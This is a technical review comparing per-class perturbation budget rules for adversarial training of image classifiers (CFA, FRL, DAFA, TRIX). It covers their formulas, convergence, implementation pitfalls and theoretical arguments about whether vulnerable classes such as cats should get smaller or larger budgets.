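Setting a separate training budget for each class requires a measurement of the network's performance on that class and a formula that turns the measurement into a budget. Three published rules use different measurements. CFA, by Wei and colleagues, uses accuracy on attacked training images. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, uses boundary error on held-out images. DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training), by Lee and colleagues, uses the network's confusions between classes. CFA gives vulnerable classes smaller budgets than resistant ones, while the other two generally give them larger ones.

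### CFA: budgets from training accuracy

After every epoch, CFA recalculates the budget of each class $k$ as

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\epsilon$$

where $t_k$ is the share of the class's attacked training images that the network classified correctly in that epoch, $\epsilon$ is the usual budget of 8/255 and $\lambda_1$ is a constant. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, classes with accuracies of 25%, 50% and 75% get budgets of 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. Every class starts at 8/255. The rule costs almost nothing, because training produces the attacked images and the network's predictions on them anyway.

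Because accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, the formula keeps the budget between 4/255 and 12/255 when $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. The budget equals 8/255 when accuracy is $1 - \lambda_1$, so a training method with higher accuracies needs a lower $\lambda_1$ to keep the average budget near 8/255. Wei and colleagues use 0.5 for standard adversarial training and 0.3 for TRADES, where training accuracy is higher. They use 0.7 for friendly adversarial training, which already stops attacks early, so that attacks on vulnerable classes do not become too weak.

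With TRADES, CFA adjusts the weight on the robustness term in the same way. If $\beta$ is the usual weight (6 in these experiments), class $k$ gets

$$\beta_k = (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

and the program divides the loss for that class by $1 + \beta_k$. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, a class at 25% accuracy gets a weight of 4.5 and a class at 75% gets 7.5. After the division, clean images account for 18% of the total weight in the vulnerable class and 12% in the resistant one. Anyone working from the published pseudocode should note that it multiplies by $\epsilon$ here instead of $\beta$. That must be a slip, since it would give a weight of about 0.03 and practically switch off the robustness term.

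The last part of CFA deals with the large swings in worst-class accuracy between epochs. From epoch 50, the program keeps a running average of the network's weights, but it adds new weights only if the worst class reaches 20% robust accuracy on a validation set made of 2% of each class. This averaging does not affect the budgets, but published results for CFA as a whole include it, so they do not measure the effect of the budget rule alone.

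### Where CFA's budgets settle

The accuracy in CFA's formula depends on the budget the class had during the epoch. If the budget falls, the next attacks are weaker, accuracy rises and the formula raises the budget again. To see where this leads, suppose that accuracy falls in a straight line, $t = a - be$, as the budget $e$ (in units of 1/255) grows. Then each epoch gives

$$e_{n+1} = 8\,(\lambda_1 + a - b\,e_n)$$

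and the budget settles at

$$e^* = \frac{8\,(\lambda_1 + a)}{1 + 8b}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the budget for a vulnerable class with $t = 0.7 - 0.05e$ goes from 8 to 6.4, 7.0 and 6.8, then settles near 6.9. The budget for a resistant class with $t = 1 - 0.03e$ goes from 8 to 10.1 and 9.6, then settles near 9.7. Each epoch multiplies the distance from the final value by $-8b$, so the budget overshoots by less each time. It would keep oscillating only if accuracy fell by at least 12.5 points for every extra 1/255, but it falls by only 5 points for the vulnerable class and 3 for the resistant one.

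Wei and colleagues say that the budget can converge to the proper range by itself. The calculation supports convergence, but nothing in the formula ensures that the final budget is the one that makes the class most robust at 8/255. The final budget also depends on $\lambda_1$, as the table shows for the same two classes.

| $\lambda_1$ | Final budget, vulnerable class (1/255) | Final budget, resistant class (1/255) |
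|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.7 | 8.0 | 11.0 |

Changing $\lambda_1$ moves both budgets together and hardly affects the difference between them. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.7 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Every value gave better average and worst-class robustness than a shared budget, and 0.5 did best. Wei and colleagues conclude that the rule does not depend heavily on $\lambda_1$. But if real classes behave like the two in the table, the test mostly varied the overall strength of the attacks and gives little evidence about how far apart the budgets of different classes should be.

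In a real network, $a$ and $b$ change during training. If the network begins to memorise its training images, $a$ might rise from 0.7 to 0.9 for the vulnerable class, which would raise the budget from 6.9 to 8.0 even if the network had become no better on new images. Jin and colleagues found a gap between the accuracy of classes on training images and on test images, so this risk is real.

### FRL: budgets from excess boundary error

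FRL fine-tunes an adversarially trained network. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 images of each class for validation. In every round, they measure each class's clean error and boundary error on these images, adjust the settings and train the network further. They aim to keep each error from exceeding its average over all classes by more than a tolerance $\tau$ of 5 or 7 percentage points.

The program can respond to an excess in two ways. It can give the class's errors more weight in the loss, or it can change the class's budget, which Xu and colleagues call "remargin". A budget update that follows their fairness constraint would be

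$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\left(\alpha\left[R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(i) - R_{\mathrm{bdy}} - \tau\right]\right)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(i)$ is the boundary error of class $i$ and $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the average. The rate $\alpha$ is 0.05 for the first 40 epochs and falls to a tenth of its previous value every 40 epochs after that. No budget may exceed 16/255, because large training budgets tend to lower clean accuracy.

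Unlike CFA, which calculates each budget afresh, FRL multiplies the previous one, so even a small excess in boundary error compounds over many rounds. FRL's budget for a class stops changing only when the class's boundary error exceeds the average by exactly the tolerance, when the budget reaches the cap, or when the rate becomes too small to matter.

Cats are the most vulnerable class, but much of their high robust error is clean error. In the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues, the boundary error for cats was 47.9%, only 7 points above the average of 40.9%. Because the update uses boundary error, a tolerance of 7 points would at first leave the budget for cats unchanged, and only the extra weight on clean error would help them.

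### The missing average in FRL's formula

The formula that Xu and colleagues print for the budget update leaves out the average:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\left(\alpha\left[R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(i) - \tau\right]\right)$$

The average does appear in their constraint and in the corresponding step of their pseudocode for loss weights. The two versions produce very different budgets. The table shows the budgets after 40 updates at $\alpha = 0.05$ with a tolerance of 5 points, using boundary errors from their PGD-trained network. For simplicity, the calculation keeps the errors constant, although in practice they would change with the budgets.

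| Class | Boundary error (%) | Budget, printed formula (1/255) | Budget, formula with the average (1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with the highest boundary error | 55.9 | 16.0 (cap) | 9.8 |
| Cat | 47.9 | 16.0 (cap) | 8.3 |
| Dog | 39.5 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| Ship | 34.4 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| Car | 28.2 | 12.7 | 5.6 |

Under the printed formula, every class's budget grows, because no class has a boundary error near 5%. Vulnerable classes reach the cap first, and resistant classes follow. If the rate stayed at 0.05, the method would eventually become ordinary adversarial training with a shared budget of 16/255.

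With the average included, most budgets shrink. Dogs get a smaller budget than before, even though their robust error of 66.4% is well above the average of 56.4%. The budgets also drift downward overall, because the differences from the average cancel out across classes of equal size and leave only the tolerance. Each update therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the budgets by $e^{-\alpha\tau}$, which lowers it by about 10% over 40 updates. An engineer can prevent this drift by rescaling the budgets after each update or by setting a minimum budget of 8/255.

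Xu and colleagues do not comment on the difference between the formulas, but their results weakly suggest that budgets rose overall, as they would under the printed formula or under a rule that never lowers them. With a 5-point tolerance, the version that changed only budgets had an average boundary error of 35.0%, compared with 41.6% for the version that changed only loss weights. With a 7-point tolerance, the figures were much closer, at 37.4% and 38.4%. Anyone who reimplements FRL should state which formula they used and report the budgets it produced.

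Hardy (2022), in *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, rebuilt FRL with a much smaller network and dataset, using about ten hours of GPU time. Larger budgets for the worst classes narrowed the gaps between classes and somewhat reduced performance. They did not make the worst classes more robust, so the gaps in robustness must have narrowed because other classes became less robust. Even at this small scale, Hardy found the settings difficult to tune thoroughly. FRL has two tolerances, two rates and a cap to set, which is more than CFA's budget rule has. It also needs a robust network to start from, which Wei and colleagues criticise as an extra computational burden.

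### DAFA: budgets from confusion between classes

Lee and colleagues argue that a class is vulnerable mainly because it is close to other classes, so DAFA shifts perturbation budget to it from similar classes that are harder to attack.

The program first trains the network in the ordinary way for 70 epochs, with the same budget for every class. It then averages the network's output probabilities over the attacked training images of each class. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ when the image belongs to class $i$. A low $p_i(i)$ means that class $i$ is vulnerable, and a high $p_i(j)$ means that the network often confuses it with class $j$. The weight of class $i$ is

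$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \begin{cases} p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if } p_i(i) < p_j(j) \\ -p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if } p_i(i) > p_j(j) \end{cases}$$

and its budget for the remaining epochs is $W_i \times 8/255$.

Suppose there are three classes with these average probabilities, and $\lambda = 1$.

| True class | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Weight | Budget (1/255) |
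|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 11.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 6.1 |

Class A is the most vulnerable, so it gains weight from both B and C. It gains 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from B and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from C, which brings its weight to 1.40. B gains 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from C. That leaves B at 1 − 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.84 and C at 1 − 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.76. B contributes more to A than C does because A's images look more like B's to the network.

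When DAFA raises one class's weight, it lowers others by the same total, so the weights always average 1 and the budgets average 8/255. This makes DAFA easier to compare with a shared budget, since any effect comes from how it divides the budget between classes. Neither CFA nor FRL guarantees a fixed average.

A simpler version of the formula, which uses $p_i(j)$ alone as the amount to transfer, would give the three classes weights of 1.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Lee and colleagues added the second factor because they got better results when, among equally similar classes, the more resistant ones gave up more weight.

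DAFA also multiplies the cross-entropy loss on clean images by $W_i$, so class A in the example gets both a larger budget and more influence on the network. Results for the full method therefore reflect both effects. Lee and colleagues do not change the weight on the robustness term, because they agree with Wei and colleagues that raising it for the worst class lowers clean accuracy without making the class more robust.

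The constant $\lambda$ matters more in DAFA than $\lambda_1$ seems to in CFA. The table shows the full method's results on CIFAR-10 under the A3 attack.

| $\lambda$ | Worst-class clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
| 1.0 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 |
| 1.5 | 64.5 | 48.4 | 32.0 |
| 2.0 | 62.2 | 47.4 | 29.3 |

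Worst-class robust accuracy peaks at $\lambda = 1.5$, but clean accuracy falls all the way down the table. Lee and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (a set of larger photographs in ten classes), where the worst classes do much worse than in CIFAR-10. How similarity is measured seems to matter less. When they compared the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities, worst-class robust accuracy was 29.6%, less than a percentage point below the original.

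### TRIX: the same weights from clean images

In TRIX, a method from 2025, Medi and colleagues reuse DAFA's weight formula, 70-epoch warm-up and values of $\lambda$, but calculate the probabilities on clean images. This usually makes the transfers smaller. In the network that Tian and colleagues examined, for example, an attack almost tripled the number of cats classified as dogs, though this is only a rough guide because it compares counts of predictions, not average probabilities. An engineer who switches from attacked to clean images will therefore probably need a larger $\lambda$ to get the same spread of budgets.

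TRIX also varies the kind of attack by class. For classes with above-average weight, it uses the usual attack, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. For the others, it uses a weaker attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class. Resistant classes therefore get both a smaller budget and a weaker attack, so comparing budgets alone understates how differently the network trains on each class.

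### Attack steps, floors and caps

A larger budget does not help if the attack has too few steps to search it. With the step size of 0.007 (about 1.8/255) that Zhang and colleagues chose for TRADES, a ten-step attack reaches the edge of a 6/255 budget in four steps and has six left to search for a better perturbation. It needs nine steps to reach the edge of a 16/255 budget, which leaves one. The class with the larger budget would face a less thorough attack, so its training accuracy would look better than it should. Lee and colleagues set the step to a quarter of the budget. Applying this rule to each class separately would let every attack reach the edge of its budget in four steps.

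DAFA needs a minimum weight because a very resistant class can lose budget to all the others. Lee and colleagues calculate that in the most extreme case with ten classes, the simpler formula would give such a class a weight of about −8. They therefore replace any weight below a small positive number with that number. A class at this minimum would train almost without attacks. It would also have little influence on the network, because the same weight multiplies its clean loss. A minimum of 0.5 would be safer, but the program would then have to reduce the other weights to keep the average at 1.

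DAFA's weights cannot exceed $1 + \lambda$, because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. This limits the budget to at most 16/255 for $\lambda = 1$ and 20/255 for $\lambda = 1.5$. FRL has an explicit cap but no minimum.

### When to measure and how often

CFA has no warm-up, but its budgets have a similar effect. If the network classifies only 20% of attacked images correctly in the first epoch, a class with that average accuracy gets a budget of 5.6/255 in the second. Budgets then grow as the network learns.

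DAFA needs a warm-up period before it calculates the class weights, so that the network has learned which classes it tends to confuse. If a network with ten classes still gave each of them a probability of about 10%, even the most vulnerable class's weight would rise by only 9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its budget would be 8.7/255. The warm-up can be short, however. Lee and colleagues tried warm-ups of 10 to 90 epochs in a run of 110, and worst-class robust accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.6%. The two shortest, 10 and 30 epochs, did about a point worse than the others. When they started from a network that was already robust, they calculated the weights after 10 epochs of fine-tuning and used them for the other 30.

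DAFA calculates the weights only once, because the work grows with the square of the number of classes. In practice that work is minor, since even 1,000 classes make only about half a million pairs. A better reason not to recalculate the weights every epoch is that using the attacks from training would create a self-reinforcing loop. A vulnerable class with a larger budget would face stronger attacks, so $p_i(i)$ would fall, and the formula would tend to raise its budget further. CFA's feedback, by contrast, is self-correcting. Measuring DAFA's probabilities with a separate attack at a fixed 8/255 would avoid the loop but require extra computation. FRL avoids the problem because its validation attack always uses the test budget.

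### Many classes and few images

FRL is the hardest of the three to scale up. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so setting aside 300 for validation would take 60% of the training data. With 30 validation images per class, the standard error of a 40% boundary error is about 9 points, which is more than the tolerance. This sampling error does not average out, because every round uses the same validation images, and an unlucky sample keeps pushing the budget in the same direction.

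CFA's accuracy estimates are less noisy because it uses all the training images. With 500 images in a class, the standard error of the class's accuracy is at most about 2.2 points, which changes the budget by less than 0.2/255. Low accuracy is a bigger problem. If the average training accuracy under attack is 25%, then $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ gives an average budget of 6/255, which unintentionally weakens training for most classes. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.75 would bring the average back to 8/255.

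CFA's threshold for averaging weights also needs changing, because it requires a worst-class accuracy of 20%, far higher than models reach on CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues had the same problem on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many classes and only 50 test images for each. They replaced worst-class accuracy with the average accuracy of the worst 20% of classes, in both the threshold and the results.

In DAFA, many small reductions can add up to a large cut in a class's weight. If a resistant class among 100 has $p_i(i) = 0.6$, and the network gives it an average probability of 0.01 on images of every other class, then with $\lambda = 1.5$ its weight would be 1 − 1.5 × 99 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.11, and its budget less than 1/255. Lee and colleagues report weights of around 1.0 with their settings, so CIFAR-100 evidently does not produce such extremes. A new dataset might, so it is worth printing its weights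 before training with them.

### Warning signs in the logs

For each class, the program should record the budget, the training accuracy at that budget, and, on held-out images, the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy at a fixed 8/255. Training accuracy alone is misleading because it can rise for a class such as cats when only the attacks on that class have become weaker. In the earlier CFA example, the same network had an accuracy of 30% on the vulnerable class at a budget of 8/255 and 36% at 6.9/255.

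If CFA's budgets rise together late in training while held-out robust accuracy stays flat or falls, the network is overfitting, and the formula is raising the budgets because accuracy on the training images is still climbing. The engineer can stop training earlier or compute the budgets from accuracies on held-out images. If a budget swings between high and low from one epoch to the next, averaging it over a few epochs should steady it.

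With FRL, budgets of 16/255 for several classes and falling clean accuracy across all classes suggest that the program is using the formula without the average. A subtler failure is that the network starts to misclassify more images of a class without any attack, which moves those images from boundary error to clean error. If the clean error for cats rose from 34.8% to 44.8% while their robust error stayed at 82.7%, their boundary error would fall from 47.9% to 37.9%, and the rule would treat cats as if they had become harder to attack. Recording clean, boundary and robust error separately makes this shift visible.

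DAFA's fixed weights can go out of date. As the vulnerable class improves, one of the similar classes that gave up budget may become the new worst class, which the log will show. The weights also depend on which of two classes is slightly more vulnerable. Suppose cats and dogs have average probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41 for their own class, and the network gives each a probability of 0.25 on attacked images of the other. Cats then gain about 0.8/255 from dogs, but if the averages were swapped, dogs would gain about as much from cats. The engineer can compare the weights from two or three neighbouring epochs to see whether such a pair is too close to rank reliably, and average the weights if it is.

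The most serious warning sign is a sharp fall in a vulnerable class's clean accuracy soon after its budget rises. When Lee and colleagues used DAFA's budgets without its loss weights in standard adversarial training, worst-class clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.9%, and worst-class robust accuracy also fell. They suggest that a network trained only on attacked images can end up assigning the area around the clean images to a third class. TRADES also trains on clean images, which may be why the same budgets did not have this effect there.

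## Deciding whether vulnerable classes need smaller or larger budgets

CFA gives cats a smaller training budget than cars, while DAFA increases the budget for cats and reduces it for similar classes that are harder to attack. Each method raised worst-class robust accuracy in its own paper's experiments. The better choice seems to depend largely on the loss function. Smaller budgets for vulnerable classes have had better results in standard adversarial training, and larger ones in TRADES.

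### The case for smaller budgets

Sun and colleagues argue that a fixed budget produces excessive perturbations for easily attacked classes, which a network cannot fit. According to Wei and colleagues, trying to fit them also lowers a vulnerable class's clean accuracy and adds little robustness, because the class depends more on the weak features that a strong attack removes.

Losing clean accuracy also limits robust accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust. The PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues classified 65.2% of cats correctly without an attack and 17.3% under one, so about 27% of the correctly classified cats were still classified correctly under attack. If a smaller budget raised clean accuracy on cats to 75%, robust accuracy would improve as long as more than 23% of the correctly classified cats did so. Robust accuracy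 on cats could therefore rise even if each cat became somewhat easier to attack.

### The case for larger budgets

The test attack uses a budget of 8/255 regardless of the training budget. If cats train at 5/255 and dogs at 9/255, the training loss does not directly train the network to label images between 5/255 and 8/255 from a cat image as cats, but it does train the network to label some of them as dogs. Lee and colleagues explain that a larger budget teaches the network to assign a wider range of inputs to a class, which pushes the decision boundary away from that class.

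Like Wei and colleagues, Medi and colleagues base their argument on features, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They say that a network stops relying on weak features for resistant classes early in training, so a mild attack is enough for those classes. For vulnerable classes, it still relies on weak features late in training, and a stronger attack is needed to stop this. As evidence, they trained a TRADES network using only attacks aimed at a random wrong class, which are weaker than ordinary ones. It did worse than ordinary TRADES on vulnerable classes such as cats and dogs, both on clean images and under PGD at 4/255, and slightly better on some resistant classes. This counts against the idea that milder attacks automatically restore clean accuracy to vulnerable classes. However, the experiment weakened the attack on every class, and it did so by changing the attack's target rather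 than its budget.

The two sides agree that a fixed budget affects images unequally. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) proves that, at the same radius, an attack adds more loss to individual images whose clean loss is already high. The paper concludes that budgets should vary with vulnerability, but the inequality alone does not establish whether more vulnerable images need smaller or larger budgets. A large increase in loss could mean that the attack is too strong for the network to learn from, or that the network most needs training on those images.

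### Where the boundary goes

Theorem 3 of Lee and colleagues makes the argument about territory precise. Two equally common classes, both with variance 1, have centres at $(\eta, \ldots, \eta)$ and $(-\eta, \ldots, -\eta)$ in $d$ dimensions. Class +1 has training budget $\epsilon_+$ and class −1 has a smaller one, $\epsilon_-$.

In each coordinate, the attack moves the centre of class +1 to $\eta - \epsilon_+$ and the centre of class −1 to $-\eta + \epsilon_-$. Because the spreads are equal, the best boundary lies midway between the attacked centres, at

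$$\frac{(\eta - \epsilon_+) + (-\eta + \epsilon_-)}{2} = -\frac{\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-}{2}$$

This is negative, so the boundary has moved away from the class with the larger budget. Writing $\Delta = \epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-$, the clean errors are

$$R(+1) = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{d}\left(\eta + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)\right), \qquad R(-1) = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{d}\left(\eta - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

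The class with the larger budget has the lower error. The wording of the published theorem reverses this, but the inequalities below it and the proof match the calculation here.

With $d = 1$, $\eta = 2$ and budgets of 1 and 0.5, the clean error starts at 2.3% for both classes, then falls to 1.2% for the class with the larger budget and rises to 4.0% for the other. The average rises to 2.6%. A test attack with the same budget for both classes moves each centre the same distance towards the boundary, so the class with the larger training budget still has the lower error.

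The formulas depend only on the difference $\Delta$ between the two budgets, so budgets of 8/255 and 6/255 give the same boundary as 4/255 and 2/255. In this model, lowering the other class's budget helps a class as much as raising its own by the same amount.

### Unequal budgets for unequal classes

The two classes in Theorem 3 are equally hard to classify, so neither is more vulnerable. The Gaussian example of Xu and colleagues does have a more vulnerable class, because one class is wider than the other. In the table, the narrow class's training budget stays at 0.5 while the wide class's varies, and both classes are tested at 0.5.

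| Wide class's training budget | Clean error, wide (%) | Clean error, narrow (%) | Robust error, wide (%) | Robust error, narrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.33 | 5.72 | 2.22 |
| 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 4.68 | 3.06 |
| 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 3.09 | 5.47 |

A larger budget helps the wide class on both measures, and a smaller one hurts it. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 moves the attacked wide class another 1 unit toward the narrow class, measured along the sum of the two coordinates. The best boundary is then 0.62 closer to the attacked centre and therefore 0.38 farther from the clean one.

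Raising the wide class's budget increases the narrow class's robust error. When the wide class's budget is 1.0, the narrow class has the higher error of the two, at 5.47%, which exceeds the worst-class error under a shared budget. The worst-class error is lowest when the wide class's budget is about 0.71. So doubling the vulnerable class's budget is too large an increase, even in a model where vulnerable classes should in principle get larger budgets.

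### When a larger budget changes the features

A real network can change which features it relies on, which is the mechanism that worries Wei and colleagues. The Gaussian model leaves this out. Its coordinates are all equally useful, so the best classifier always weights them equally, and unequal budgets can only move the boundary.

The *CFA* model has the opposite limitation. The number $w$ adjusts the classifier's reliance on a robust feature versus weak ones, but the classifier has no term that would shift its predictions towards one class. The model can still be trained with a separate budget for each class. Take the case of one weak feature and the values used earlier ($p_{+1} = 0.85$, $p_{-1} = 0.7$, $\eta = 0.4$). If training attacks only the vulnerable class, with a budget of 0.2, the value of $w$ that gives the best average training accuracy rises from 1.55 to about 2.15.

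| Training attack | Clean accuracy, vulnerable (%) | Clean accuracy, resistant (%) | Robust accuracy, vulnerable (%) | Robust accuracy, resistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 84.7 | 62.0 | 74.7 |
| Vulnerable class only | 70.8 | 85.1 | 67.4 | 81.7 |

Here, giving the vulnerable class a larger budget lowers its clean accuracy, and the resistant class gains more robustness than it does. This is the best theoretical case for giving vulnerable classes smaller budgets. This model and the Gaussian model give different results for the vulnerable class's clean accuracy and its position relative to the other class, but in both models the vulnerable class becomes more robust when its own budget grows.

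That prediction depends on something missing from both models, such as limited capacity. Each toy classifier finds the best setting for its few parameters, with unlimited data. A deep network may fail to fit the strongly attacked cat images, memorise them without improving on new ones, or fit them by getting other images wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether these problems outweigh the benefit at 8/255.

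### Changing one class at a time

Xu and colleagues varied the training budget for the deer class of CIFAR-10 from the usual 8/255 to 20/255, and kept it fixed for the other nine classes. The top of this range is above the cap of 16/255 that FRL normally uses. Larger budgets lowered boundary error and robust error on deer without raising clean error on deer. Giving more weight to boundary error on deer also lowered that error, but raised clean error.

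Deer became less robust at the best epochs when Wei and colleagues raised the budget for all classes beyond 8/255, but more robust when Xu and colleagues raised it only for deer. Both results make sense if the larger shared budget hurt deer by strengthening attacks on the classes that compete with it, as in the Gaussian model. However, the results are only loosely comparable because the two groups trained their networks differently. Wei and colleagues also found that larger shared budgets help deer if training runs long enough.

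The deer experiment also did not include a budget below the usual one, so it can't show whether a smaller budget would have helped as well. Xu and colleagues reported results only for deer, so the loss for the other animals is unknown.

Lee and colleagues tested their theorem on two real classes by training three TRADES networks with different combinations of budgets to tell birds from cats. They attacked every network at 6/255. When the two classes had different budgets, the one with the larger budget had higher accuracy, with and without the attack. They repeated the experiment with standard adversarial training and got the same result.

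The bird-and-cat networks show that the boundary moves in the predicted direction in a deep network. But with only two classes, a network that stops classifying a region of inputs as birds must classify it as cats, whereas a ten-class network can assign it to a third class.

### Budgets without the other changes

Most published methods change more than the budgets, so their overall results cannot show whether vulnerable classes need smaller or larger ones. The table shows the cases in which researchers changed only the class budgets. All the results are for CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 8/255, and each arrow runs from the result with shared budgets to the result with class budgets. WRN28 is a larger network than the others.

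| Budget rule | Vulnerable classes get | Training method | Test attack | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Smaller budgets | Standard | AutoAttack | 46.7 → 47.6 | 20.1 → 22.8 |
| CFA | Smaller budgets | TRADES | AutoAttack | 48.3 → 48.4 | 21.7 → 22.5 |
| DAFA | Larger budgets | Standard | A3 | 48.7 → 48.9 | 18.3 → 15.2 |
| DAFA | Larger budgets | TRADES | A3 | 49.8 → 49.5 | 21.3 → 23.6 |
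| DAFA | Larger budgets | TRADES, WRN28 | A3 | 54.0 → 53.5 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
| DAFA, rerun | Larger budgets | TRADES | PGD | 54.5 → 54.6 | 26.8 → 31.2 |
| TRIX | Larger budgets | TRADES, mixed attacks | PGD | 53.9 → 53.5 | 28.2 → 30.7 |

The first two rows come from Wei and colleagues, the next three from Lee and colleagues, and the last two from Medi and colleagues. In the TRIX row, the network with shared budgets already used the weaker, targeted attacks to train on resistant classes, so the change comes from the budgets. The DAFA rule gained 4.4 points in the rerun by Medi and colleagues but 2.3 in the original. The rerun used plain PGD and a different baseline, so the larger gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

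Remargin, the version of FRL that adjusts budgets, does not belong in the table because its improvement cannot be credited to budgets alone. Its worst-class robust error was about 75%, compared with 82.7% for standard adversarial training. But Xu and colleagues describe it as replacing the weights on boundary error with budget changes, which apparently leaves the extra weights on clean error in place. It also fine-tunes an existing network for additional epochs.

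### Standard training and TRADES point different ways

The results conflict much less when grouped by training method. In standard adversarial training, smaller budgets for vulnerable classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by 2.7 points, and larger ones lowered it by 3.0. In TRADES, smaller budgets raised it by only 0.8 points, while larger ones always raised it by more than 2.

The split fits the suggestion of Lee and colleagues that a third class can take over the area around the clean images if the network trains only on attacked ones, as it does in standard adversarial training but not in TRADES. They tested this by adding training near the clean images to standard adversarial training. Their method, adversarial vertex mixup, replaces each attacked image with a random point on the line between it and the clean image:

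$$x' = x + a\delta, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

The label stays the same. With this change, DAFA's larger budgets raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points, to 16.4%, instead of lowering it. Average robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 41.6% to 41.8%.

The result supports that explanation but doesn't rule out another. Because $a$ is random, the mixed images are also closer to the clean ones on average, so the method weakens the attack on every class. A larger nominal budget for cats may just make up for some of that weakening. Training on the clean image alongside the full attack would separate the two effects.

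The bird-and-cat experiment fits this explanation too. Larger budgets helped there even in standard adversarial training, and with only two classes, no third class could expand its region. Theorem 3 also assumes two classes, so it could not have predicted the failure with ten.

### Robust overfitting and the best epoch

Wei and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of FRL's larger budgets to reduced robust overfitting late in training, and argue that these budgets don't raise the peak robust accuracy the network reaches earlier. If so, FRL would look good only in comparisons at the last epoch. Their results allow a partial test of this explanation. The table gives worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with and without a running average of the network's weights.

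| Method | Best epoch (%) | Last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 21.7 | 18.5 |
| FRL | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| TRADES, averaged weights | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| FRL, averaged weights | 25.6 | 24.5 |
| TRADES with full CFA | 26.5 | 21.5 |

Without averaging, FRL leads TRADES by 3.7 points at the best epoch and by 4.6 at the last. The lead at the best epoch should have been close to zero if FRL were ahead only because it overfits less. With averaging, the leads are 1.4 and 3.8 points, which fits that explanation much better. CFA is ahead of averaged FRL by 0.9 points at the best epoch but behind by 3.0 at the last. All these figures reflect FRL's loss weights as well as its budgets, so they cannot show how much the budgets contribute to its leads.

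Overfitting is less likely to explain DAFA's gains in TRADES. Lee and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and averaged the results of the last five epochs. This schedule left little time for robust overfitting to develop, and their TRADES baseline showed no sign of a late collapse, with an average robust accuracy of 49.8%.

Wei and colleagues also object that FRL improves its worst class at the expense of the others, which they consider unfair. At the best epoch, FRL's average robust accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 48.3% for TRADES. The objection applies less to DAFA, which also gives vulnerable classes larger budgets, because its budgets alone lowered TRADES's average by only 0.3 points.

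### Near rivals, distant classes and the overall level

CFA and DAFA are less opposed than they first appear, because a class shares most of its boundary with a few similar classes. Under CFA, birds, cats, deer and dogs all had budgets below 8/255, and the other classes had larger ones. The model therefore trained against weaker attacks both on cats and on several of the classes most similar to them.

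Suppose the network correctly classifies 30% of attacked cats, 40% of attacked dogs and 80% of attacked cars in training. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, CFA gives them budgets of 6.4/255, 7.2/255 and 10.4/255. Cats have a much smaller budget than cars, but the network mistakes few attacked cats for cars. Their budget is only 0.8/255 smaller than that of dogs, and Theorem 3 would move the boundary between cats and dogs by half that difference. The attacks on both classes are also weaker, so training places fewer conflicting demands on the network in the space between them. This could help cats even though the small shift in the boundary does not.

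DAFA targets the boundary between close neighbours. Lee and colleagues illustrate why with three classes of equal spread on a line. In a numerical version of their example, class A is centred at 0, its near neighbour B at 3 and a distant class C at −5. All three have a standard deviation of 1, and the boundaries lie halfway between the centres. Class A has an error of 7.3%. Moving its boundary with B by 0.04 lowers A's error by half a percentage point and raises B's by about the same amount. Achieving the same reduction by moving A's boundary with C requires a shift of 0.53 and raises C's error by 1.8 points.

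So cats could benefit both from weaker attacks on all the animals and from a larger budget relative to dogs. Tian and colleagues made cats more robust by weakening the robustness term for dogs alone, which is consistent with either rule. Both rules reduce the attack strength for at least some of the worst class's neighbours.

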